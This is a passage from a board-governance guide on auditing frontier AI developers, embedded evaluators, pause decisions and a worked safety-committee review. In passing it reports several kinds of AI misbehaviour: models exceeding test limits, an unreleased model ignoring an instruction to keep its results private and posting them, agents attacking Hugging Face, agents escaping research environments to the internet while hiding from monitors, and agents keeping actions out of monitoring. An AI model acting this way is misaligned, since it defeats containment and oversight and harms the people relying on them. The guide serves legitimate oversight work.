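### Whether directors can judge the evidence

Most directors could not judge whether those 200 sabotage attempts were difficult enough for the test to be informative, and a better paper will not change that. It might even leave them overestimating how much they understand, after reading a few pages of figures.

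A director needs no training in machine learning to notice that a risk exceeds the tolerance, that two results conflict or that nobody consulted the engineers who run the scheduler. But judging how difficult a sabotage test is takes technical expertise, so the committee needs an expert who does not answer to the executives.

An expert member can assess the evidence, as Paul Christiano now can on OpenAI's committee. A second expert is worth finding, because the other directors can then hear where the two disagree rather than having to accept one person's judgment.

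An independent adviser is easier to find than a director. The committee should choose and pay the adviser itself, give them the whole file and ask for one page on the weakest step in the argument. The field is small, and many qualified people depend on AI developers for work. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are a sensible guide: reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, no close personal ties to its staff, and a livelihood that does not depend entirely on companies like it.

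Directors can also talk to the people who ran the tests. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, on why outside assessors need to interview employees: "They help you find your blind spots." The assessors now working inside OpenAI have limited access to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, for example, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, although assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

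A board has no reason to accept such limits. Each quarter, two members of the hypothetical developer's committee choose three testers from the test records and speak to them without executives present. Some of what they hear will be mistaken or come from someone with a grievance, so they check it against the file before acting on it. They always ask which test the person would run with another month. If all three testers name the same one, the committee asks the chief risk officer why nobody has run it.

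## Having the evidence checked by people outside the project

The testers who meet the committee each quarter may know which test is missing, but they depend on the company for their jobs and can describe only work they took part in. The directors need someone who was not involved in that work to tell them whether it was sound.

Directors can be misinformed even if every executive is honest. Suppose the invented developer's head of product, chief risk officer and chief executive each report that model A's filter defeats 93% of attacking groups. Their agreement adds no evidence if all three took the figure from one test by one team. If that test was too easy, all three are wrong, and questioning them further will not reveal the error.

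A small calculation shows how much a second source can add. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and the company's staff pass every sound model and half of the flawed ones. The chance that a model they have passed is flawed is:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 11%

If an outside tester who catches 80% of flaws by different methods also passes the model, the chance that it is flawed falls from 11% to about 2%. If the outsider only rereads the staff's results and misses whatever they missed, the chance stays at 11%. The committee should therefore ask where an outsider's evidence came from before treating the report as a second opinion.

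### Procedures, safeguards and remaining risk

Outsiders can check whether staff followed the company's procedures, whether the safeguards work, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose an auditor confirms that staff ran every required test of model A on time and that the right people signed the results. An evaluator then spends three weeks attacking the filter and finds that it stops only 84% of groups, against a target of 90%. Both reports are correct, because the auditor checked the procedures and the evaluator tested the safeguard. Even if staff repaired the filter, whether the remaining risk is acceptable would also depend on how often criminals try to get past it and how much harm the directors will tolerate.

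Outsiders can test the reasoning behind a risk judgement, although the decision belongs to the directors. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, how it framed its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey would have found nothing wrong. METR was criticising the report's argument, so the conclusion could still be true.

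### Designing an internal audit function

Internal audit is the outside check closest to the work, because its staff usually work for the company but not on the project. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out four design questions: which risks to audit, who should audit them, how often, and with what information. They rated the options by judgement, drawing on other industries, because they found little evidence that checks at AI developers yet go beyond narrow technical claims to cover how the whole company controls risk.

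Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which risks can be audited. A *model-level* audit examines the model, for example whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour. This is the most direct check, but it requires scarce experts, can delay a release, and goes out of date as people find new attacks. A *system-level* audit examines what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work, and their findings stay valid for longer. They can show whether staff would notice an attack on the filter, but not how often attacks succeed. A *governance-level* audit examines who makes decisions and whether the company follows its own safety framework. It costs the least and its findings stay valid the longest, but it is also the easiest to pass with good documents alone. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax,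 the credit agency that attackers breached in 2017, which had risk registers and incident policies but had left known flaws unpatched.

Choosing an auditor means trading off independence, expertise and access. Employees know the systems and can work within the company's security arrangements, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. The few employees with enough technical skill may also have built the controls they would be auditing, so they need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the models, and the company has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists where needed. The drawback is that each side may assume the other is following up a finding.

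Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier releases at about 110 days, so a year-old audit would predate about three releases. Full quarterly audits would be more current, but each can occupy the audited staff for weeks, and those staff often run the safety tests. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or the period after an incident. A rapid review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks and offers less certainty. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone has to verify the software that runs them.

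Auditors normally expect unrestricted information, but copies of model weights are dangerous if stolen. Auditors can learn how a control should work from organisation charts and written procedures, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to check whether it does. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from documents alone, so it could recommend better methods but not confirm the results. Companies can restrict how auditors use sensitive material instead of withholding it. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the raw reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Auditors who cannot get what they need should state that they offer only *limited assurance*. The invented developer puts that phrase in the first paragraph of any board paper that relies on their work.

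The invented developer's audit plan combines these choices.

| Subject | How often | Who does it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions and escalation | Yearly | Internal audit | Minutes, interviews, incident log |
| Controls on model C and the test environments | Twice a year, with automated daily checks | Internal audit | Access logs, alerts, settings |
| Dangerous-capability tests of A and E | At each major version or capability threshold | Head of audit with outside evaluators | Transcripts and monitored access to the models |
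| The committee's own work | Every two years | An outside firm, reporting to the full board | Board papers and interviews with directors |

The committee's own work gets an outside firm because the head of audit answers to the committee and would find it awkward to criticise.

### Who may dismiss the head of audit

The head of audit should report on AI risk directly to the board safety committee, and to the chief executive only for administration, such as payroll and office space. Only the board should be able to appoint or dismiss that person. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards take the same position. At the invented developer, the full board votes on the committee's advice, and any executive who sits on the board leaves the room.

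Executives can weaken an auditor without dismissing them. For example, a chief executive who sets the audit budget could respond to a critical report by cutting audit staff. The committee therefore also approves the head of audit's pay, budget and yearly plan, and meets with them alone every quarter. Executives may complain to the committee about a poor auditor, and the committee should take such complaints seriously because some will be justified.

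### What the law and the Accord require

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign the Code to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already met the Code's conditions. It is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, since it could otherwise use them to train the model to pass.

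Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Directors should ask counsel what the audit covers, because an audit of whether a company follows its own framework would not show that the safeguards work. A trial audit in 2027 would give the company time to fix its records before the legal deadline.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models could have used the certification as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Their two-year legislative session ended on August 31, 2026, so counsel should confirm what became of both bills before a committee bases plans on either.

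Under the White House Accord, companies promised to have an external auditor or evaluator in place by the end of 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. The criticism is still fair, because two companies could both keep the promise while receiving very different amounts of scrutiny.

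| Outside check | Force | What it examines | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary code for complying with a binding law | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards | Applies to signatories, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Counsel to confirm the scope | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills | Certification of models; registration of auditors | Counsel to confirm the outcome |
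| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether controls and monitoring work | Auditor due by December 31, 2026 |
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | METR team at work since October |
| OpenAI's pledge | Voluntary | Selected alignment and monitoring questions | Agreements with four assessors |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

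According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

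Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The middle tier offers more information and the right to publish without approval, and the highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. A director who reads that "an outside evaluator reviewed the model" should ask what access the evaluator had, because the company can block reports from evaluators in the lowest tier.

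Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Banks do not choose their examiners, who have the backing of a regulator's powers. Jacob Krell objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell works for Suzu Labs, which sells AI security services and would gain from a larger market for audits.

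The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose six assessors want to read the records of the 40,000 tasks that model C did last quarter, at six minutes each. That is 4,000 hours of reading, which would take them 22 weeks at 30 hours a week each. In six weeks they could read 27% of the records. Even if those were a random sample and contained no sabotage, the assessors could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that there were nine cases among the rest. Six people can find a common problem or examine one question thoroughly, but they cannot certify that nothing went wrong.

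### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on November 16, are more limited. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of such terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not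 comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

So by the assessor's own account, this pilot falls short of what Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole programme. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

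thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may learn a good deal about the models and safeguards, but the committee will need internal audit or another firm to find out whether staff followed the rules. California's lawsuit concerns that question too, since it alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies before the Hugging Face attack.

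### How an outside check loses its independence

An assessor paid by the company has a reason to keep the client happy. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR also accepts no compensation, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Unpaid evaluators still depend on the companies, which can deny a critical evaluator access next time. They also rely on donors, who may not want to fund checks on such rich companies.

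Other business between a developer and its evaluator is a bigger problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, and Accenture could lose more from damaging that partnership than it earns from an honest evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. The signatories may gain work if large consultancies are excluded, but auditors in other fields face similar limits for good reason. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A board should want to know about any such talks before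 it relies on an assessor's findings.

A company can also get a favourable report by choosing what the assessor tests. If model C's weak point is its access to the training scheduler, an assessor hired to test its answers to dangerous biology questions may honestly find nothing wrong. Time limits can also cause assessors to miss problems. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

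Disputes over publication usually concern trade secrets, some of which bear directly on risk. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that executives overruled a safety warning, which nobody outside could exploit.

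OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. The public will therefore learn nothing from the pilot about the kind of model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. When findings are withheld from the public, more depends on those directors acting on them.

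Apollo faces even stricter limits on publishing what employees say. It can publish information from staff discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some staff may also hesitate to talk to assessors after reading about dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them. A CNBC story, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

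### The engagement letter

A committee can prevent many of these problems through the engagement letter, the contract for the assessor's work. At the invented developer, the committee chair signs it, and executives cannot change or end it. The letter for an assessment of models C and E has these terms.

| Subject | Term | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The committee sets the questions; the assessor may add others and lists what it did not examine | A favourable report on the easy part |
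| Access | The same models, logs and documents as the chief risk officer's staff; any refusal goes to the chair within two working days | Executives narrowing the work unnoticed |
| Staff | Private interviews with anyone, and no punishment for honest answers | Employees keeping quiet |
| Time | Eight weeks, counted from the day all access works | Half the period going on passwords and approvals |
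| Pay and conflicts | A fixed fee from the committee's budget, whatever the result; no other business between the two for two years before or after | Hope of further work |
| Reporting | The full report reaches directors and executives on the same day; the assessor can call the chair at any time | Executives softening the draft |
| Publication | Within 60 days; redactions only in categories the letter lists, with a right to dispute them publicly | Indefinite delay |
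| Containment | Agreed limits on every test; each side reports an escape within an hour | The assessment causing an incident |
| Follow-up | Every finding gets an owner and a date, and the assessor retests the repair | Executives closing findings on their own word |

The containment term addresses the risks of outside testing. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits.

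Executives get ten working days to correct factual errors in the report and write a response, which the committee reads alongside it. Their objections may be right, since an outsider can misread a log that an engineer would understand at once, but the assessor decides whether to change a conclusion. If staff cannot repair a security flaw within 60 days, the chair can postpone publishing the technical details but cannot delay disclosing that the assessor found a serious flaw.

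The retest is the term executives are most likely to resist, because it costs money after the main work is over. Suppose the assessor finds that the monitors do not record some of model C's commands to the training scheduler. The head of research adds logging, checks that it works and marks the finding as closed. A month later, the assessor sends 20 test commands through the scheduler, and two are missing from the log. Both came from a tool that the team added after the repair. The finding stays open, and the committee now knows to ask who approves new tools for C.

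## Holding the review and recording a decision

Directors need to set a date for revisiting each open audit finding, such as the commands missing from the scheduler's log. The invented developer's committee has five members, who can each give 30 hours a quarter. Its calendar divides those hours as follows.

| Meeting | When | Hours per member, with reading |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio review | Once a quarter, on all five models | 10 |
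| Short meetings | In each of the two months between | 4 |
| Stage reviews | Before a large training run, internal use or an external release | 10, enough for two |
| Emergency sessions and staff interviews | When needed | 6 |

The short meetings deal with the incidents that the escalation rules send to the "next meeting", which could otherwise wait almost three months.

The chair, any two other members or the chief risk officer can call an emergency session at two hours' notice. At that session, the committee can stop work, restrict it or have staff warn outsiders. It can't approve anything new, because nobody will have had time to test the executives' account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a fast track for urgent risks, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report and the group's chair coordinates with the company's leaders. The fast track has no step for the board's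 committee, so a company that copies it should add one.

### Reviews before each stage

The EU Code's six-month updates are too infrequent to set the board's review schedule, and they cover only models on the market. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company only to deciding every six months whether to update a report, and one of its exceptions covers any model that counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A company could therefore go a year without a new report on a model and still follow its own rules. The invented developer reviews every model each quarter and schedules its EU updates for the two weeks after a review, so that they use figures the directors have already asked about.

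The safety reviews OpenAI described on November 18, 2026 separate three stages in a model's life: research in closed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. During training, when the company is less sure how the model will behave, it relies more on containment and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's alignment and controls in the surrounding system. The invented developer's directors therefore look for different evidence at each stage.

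| Review | What executives request | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run (E) | Chips, tools and a compute limit | Attempts to break containment; predicted abilities; whether safeguards will be ready in time |
| Before internal use (C) | Access to company systems | Behaviour during training; limits on access; how fast staff can undo damage |
| Before external release (A, B and D) | Access for customers or the public | Resistance to misuse; monitoring after release; whether the company can withdraw the model |

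The review before internal use is the easiest to omit, since no customer is waiting and no law sets a deadline. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that one unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. A review can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. The first approval for internal use should therefore be limited, perhaps to 20 employees for two weeks, with a second review before anyone else gets access.

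The stage rule also needs a default for when a review has not taken place. At the invented developer, the model stays at its current stage until the review happens. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the company's leaders could decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group could not hold up a launch by withholding its advice.

### The agenda

The quarterly review lasts four hours.

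| Item | Minutes | What directors need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes to the register | 15 | Which models are new, altered, retired or in a new legal category |
| 2. Triggers since the last meeting | 30 | Whether each finding reached the right person on time |
| 3. Overdue actions | 20 | Who is late, and what should stop until they finish |
| 4. Models needing a decision | 120 | Whether the evidence supports what executives want |
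| 5. Audit findings | 30 | Which weaknesses affect more than one model |
| 6. Resources | 25 | Whether staff can do the work the committee has just ordered |

Overdue actions come before the decisions because a team that has not met last quarter's conditions may be about to ask for more access. With this order, directors could vote on a model before hearing what the auditors found, so any audit finding about a particular model goes into that model's paper. Item 5 is for findings about the company's procedures. Resources come last because each decision creates work. If the committee orders three new tests and the testers have no chips to run them on, the tests will be overdue in three months.

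### Six possible decisions

| Decision | Effect | What staff need to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The model continues as requested | The exact version, users and tools, so that anything else is a new request |
| Accept with conditions and an expiry date | It continues while the conditions hold | An owner, a date and a test for each condition; access that ends automatically |
| Restrict access | Fewer people, tools or systems | Permissions set in software, with logs for internal audit |
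| Delay | The release or next stage waits | A lock in the release system; a list of the evidence that would end the delay |
| Stop training | The run halts | Control of the chips; a list of work that may continue; a named person who can restart it |
| Withdraw | Users lose the model | Contracts that allow it; a replacement for customers who depend on it; secure storage of the weights |

For model D, withdrawal would only end downloads from the company's own site.

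A stop order needs a precise scope because "pause" can mean several things. When OpenAI paused some work in August, the technology site tbreak pointed out that the pause covered training and that the company went on serving customers. A stop order also depends on the equipment used to carry it out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research job that runs a model, so the person ordering a stop does not have to find out who owns each job.

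The company should also write the condition for restarting work before it pauses any. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it let some Astra work continue under stricter security requirements and paused the rest. It is hard to tell whether this followed the rule, because it is unclear whether the new requirements counted as the security standards the framework called for. OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework at the time.

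### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

| Date | Decision | How long it lasted | Directors' known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic narrows its pledge to pause | Permanent change of policy | Earlier policy required board approval |
| July 20 (disclosed) | OpenAI pauses staff access to a model for long tasks | Not known | Not known |
| August 18 (announced) | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and holds its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold at the announcement | The announcement mentions none |
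| August 31 (announced) | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Not known |
| September 20 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | 11 days | Not known |
| September 28 (announced) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No release date since | Not known |

OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also describes an earlier pause. Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped using its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. Staff then cleared the jobs one at a time, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This is a good method for a board to copy, because it keeps a pause from delaying the tests needed to end it.

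According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. tbreak quotes the Cambridge researcher Gina Neff, who dismissed the pause as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own promises are enough when no government checks them. Her objection is hard to answer from the announcement alone, because outsiders could not check what had stopped or why it was safe to resume, though a board can check both.

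Anthropic, by contrast, argued that month that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two positions are compatible, because a company can stop its riskiest environments without stopping all work on a model. But a director who had heard only the first would have underestimated how much was on hold.

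The September pause has the best-documented restart. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how it tested its repairs. In these tests, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed the problems they had found and resumed training on October 1. It wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A director would also want to know about routes that take some effort, since the agents in July were persistent.

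An OpenAI executive, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, gave the public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product in October, but dropped it shortly before its developer conference, when the company was probably under pressure to announce something.

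The Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt that release, but it isn't publicly known whether it met, voted or was only told the result. If executives stopped the model on their own, the oversight system may have worked as it should. The committee would still need the threshold in writing, with numbers, because executives will want to compare the next version with it. The evidence of the committee's involvement is clearer for o1-preview in 2024. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that the committee reviewed that model's safety results before launch.

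### Whether a pause should depend on competitors

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the policy in force since February 24, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Changes to the earlier policy needed the board's approval, so the directors presumably voted on this change.

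There is a serious case for the change. If one careful developer stops for six months while three others continue, the dangerous capability may arrive at about the same time, from a less careful company. The developer that stopped would lose revenue and the advanced models its researchers use to study safety. Outsiders may also rely on a promise, so one that executives would abandon under pressure is worse than a weaker one they would keep. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning in its November proposal for shared capability thresholds, which aims partly to keep cautious companies from suffering commercially.

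But some of the harm doesn't depend on how fast competitors move. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own tests, and they would have been just as dangerous if every other developer had been a year ahead. A lead is also hard to measure, because companies keep their best models private for months, and the executives who estimate it are the ones who want to continue. And the rule works badly if everyone adopts it. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to pause. In a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners, none would have to.

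How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on how long it pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and 11 days in September and was still among the leading developers afterwards, so the fear of falling behind may be exaggerated for short pauses. It may still be justified for long ones, since no leading developer has tried pausing for six months.

OpenAI's 2025 framework makes a narrower allowance for competition. The company may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. This is better than a test based on a lead because it requires an observable event and a public acknowledgement. Its weakness is that the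 least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards.

A board can consider competitors' models for some risks and not others. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, restricting model A may prevent little harm. Executives at the invented developer can therefore raise a competitor's model when the risk is misuse by outsiders. They do so in writing, with evidence that the other model is available, and any relaxation lapses after three months. The developer never considers competitors when deciding on containment, monitoring or internal use, because what other companies do has no bearing on whether model C might escape its test environment or sabotage model E. In the longer run, companies need a way to stop together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating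 the pace across companies and countries.

### A review of the five models

The invented developer's committee meets on April 15, 2027. Members received the papers on April 8, five working days earlier.

The register shows that the new version of model A has passed California's compute threshold, so its release will require a transparency report. Two serious triggers have occurred since the last meeting. An outside evaluator found that the filter shared by models A, B and C stops 84% of attacking groups, against a target of 90%. Model E took over a hardened server in 8 of 50 runs, so the company cannot rule out that its true success rate reaches the 20% threshold. The safeguards for that level are not ready, so the company stopped training model E on April 9, as its rules require. The only overdue action is the retest of model B, which is five weeks late because its testers were working on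 model A.

For model A, the directors compare the yearly risk of a major attack with their tolerance of 1%. The new version would double a criminal group's chance of success from 25% to 50%:

current version: 0.20 × 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.8%

new version: 0.20 × 0.16 × 0.50 = 1.6%

They let the current version run for another month while the team repairs the filter, and they delay the new version. A filter that stops 90% of groups would bring the new version's risk down to exactly 1%, with no margin for error, so they require 92%, which gives 0.8%.

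The decision on Model B is simpler. Nobody has tested its latest changes, but staff tested the previous version, so customers get that version until the retest is finished.

Executives want C to have access to staff chat, read-only access to the scheduler and E's code, and write access to other research code. The paper includes the assessor's finding that two of 20 test commands to the scheduler were missing from the log. Without a complete log, staff cannot show that C's access to the scheduler is really read-only, so the committee refuses access to the scheduler and grants the rest. One member votes against the decision because nobody has tested how well C persuades people.

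For D, staff repeated the attack tests with the newest public tools and estimated a group's chance of success at 3%. Users can remove D's safeguards, so the yearly risk is 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.03, or 0.6%. The directors accept it, knowing they could do little about the existing copies in any case.

The committee spends most of its time on model E. The head of research asks to restart training at once. She argues that a competitor will release a similar model in June and that 40,000 idle chips cost about $13 million a week at $2 per chip-hour. The chair rules out the first argument because the risk concerns containment. Her second argument needs an answer, although the true cost is lower because the chips can do other work. Two members would let training resume without tools. The other three want a larger test first because they do not know whether E has crossed the threshold, and because the safeguards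 will not be ready until May 20.

Finally, the committee turns to resources. The chief risk officer is 700 GPU-days short for the quarter's planned tests, and a fresh 385-run test of E needs another 770, at two GPU-days a run. On the chips that E was using, all of that takes:

(700 + 770) ÷ 40,000 = 0.037 days, or about 53 minutes

The tests will take longer than that, because each run takes hours and people have to check the results. But by this calculation, a lack of chips is no reason to skip them. The chair reads out each decision before the meeting ends, and members receive this minute the next day.

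> **Board safety committee, April 15, 2027. Five members present. Executives left before each vote.**

| Model | Decision and vote | Reason | Conditions, owners and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, current | Accept with conditions until May 14; 5–0 | Risk 0.8%, but filter below target | Head of product repairs the filter by May 7; the outside evaluator retests it by May 13 |
| A, new version | Delay; 5–0 | Risk 1.6%, above tolerance | Filter must stop 92% of groups in the evaluator's retest; legal drafts the transparency report by May 13 |
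| B | Restrict to the last tested version; 5–0 | Latest changes untested | Head of product switches versions by April 16; chief risk officer finishes the retest by May 7 |
| C | Accept in part until July 15; 4–1 | Tolerance for unnoticed sabotage rules out write access to E's code; scheduler log incomplete | No scheduler access; head of research tests C's persuasion of staff by May 31; access ends if C gets a new tool, monitors catch under 85% of attempts, or C passes an access control |
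| D | Accept until October 15; 5–0 | Risk 0.6% | Chief risk officer repeats the attack tests by October 1, or sooner if public tools improve |
| E | Keep training stopped; 3–2 | Threshold not ruled out; safeguards not ready | Chief risk officer completes 385 runs by April 29; committee meets April 30; only the committee can restart training |

> One member dissented on Model C and would refuse it write access to research code until staff have tested it for persuasion. Two members dissented on Model E and would resume its training without tools, because the finding concerns what E can do with tools. The chief executive will release 1,470 GPU-days for testing by April 19.

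The minute is short, but someone who did not attend the meeting could use it to check whether the company has done what the committee decided. It also records that the vote on E was close, which will matter on April 30 if the larger test is also inconclusive.

### How reviews fail

Papers often arrive late, and sometimes this helps the person who wrote them. If the paper on model A arrives the night before the meeting, directors can either approve something they have not read or be blamed for holding up a release. The invented developer moves any late item to a later meeting. Until then, the model keeps only the access it already has, and it loses that access if the existing approval expires. Because a late paper delays the decision its writer wants, most papers will probably arrive on time.

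Sometimes the company has in effect decided before the committee meets. Suppose the head of product has told two large customers that they will get the new version of A on May 1. The directors can still vote to delay it, but that would break a promise, and some members will vote for a release they would have turned down a month earlier. Sales staff should therefore give no dates for a model that needs the committee's approval. Each paper should also list every commitment the company has made, including launch events and signed contracts. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can still say no at a late stage, but a board should not routinely rely on that.

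A condition is unreliable when the team that has to meet it also reports whether it has. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The patches may work, but if restarting model E depended on one, the committee would want someone outside the team to try to break it first.

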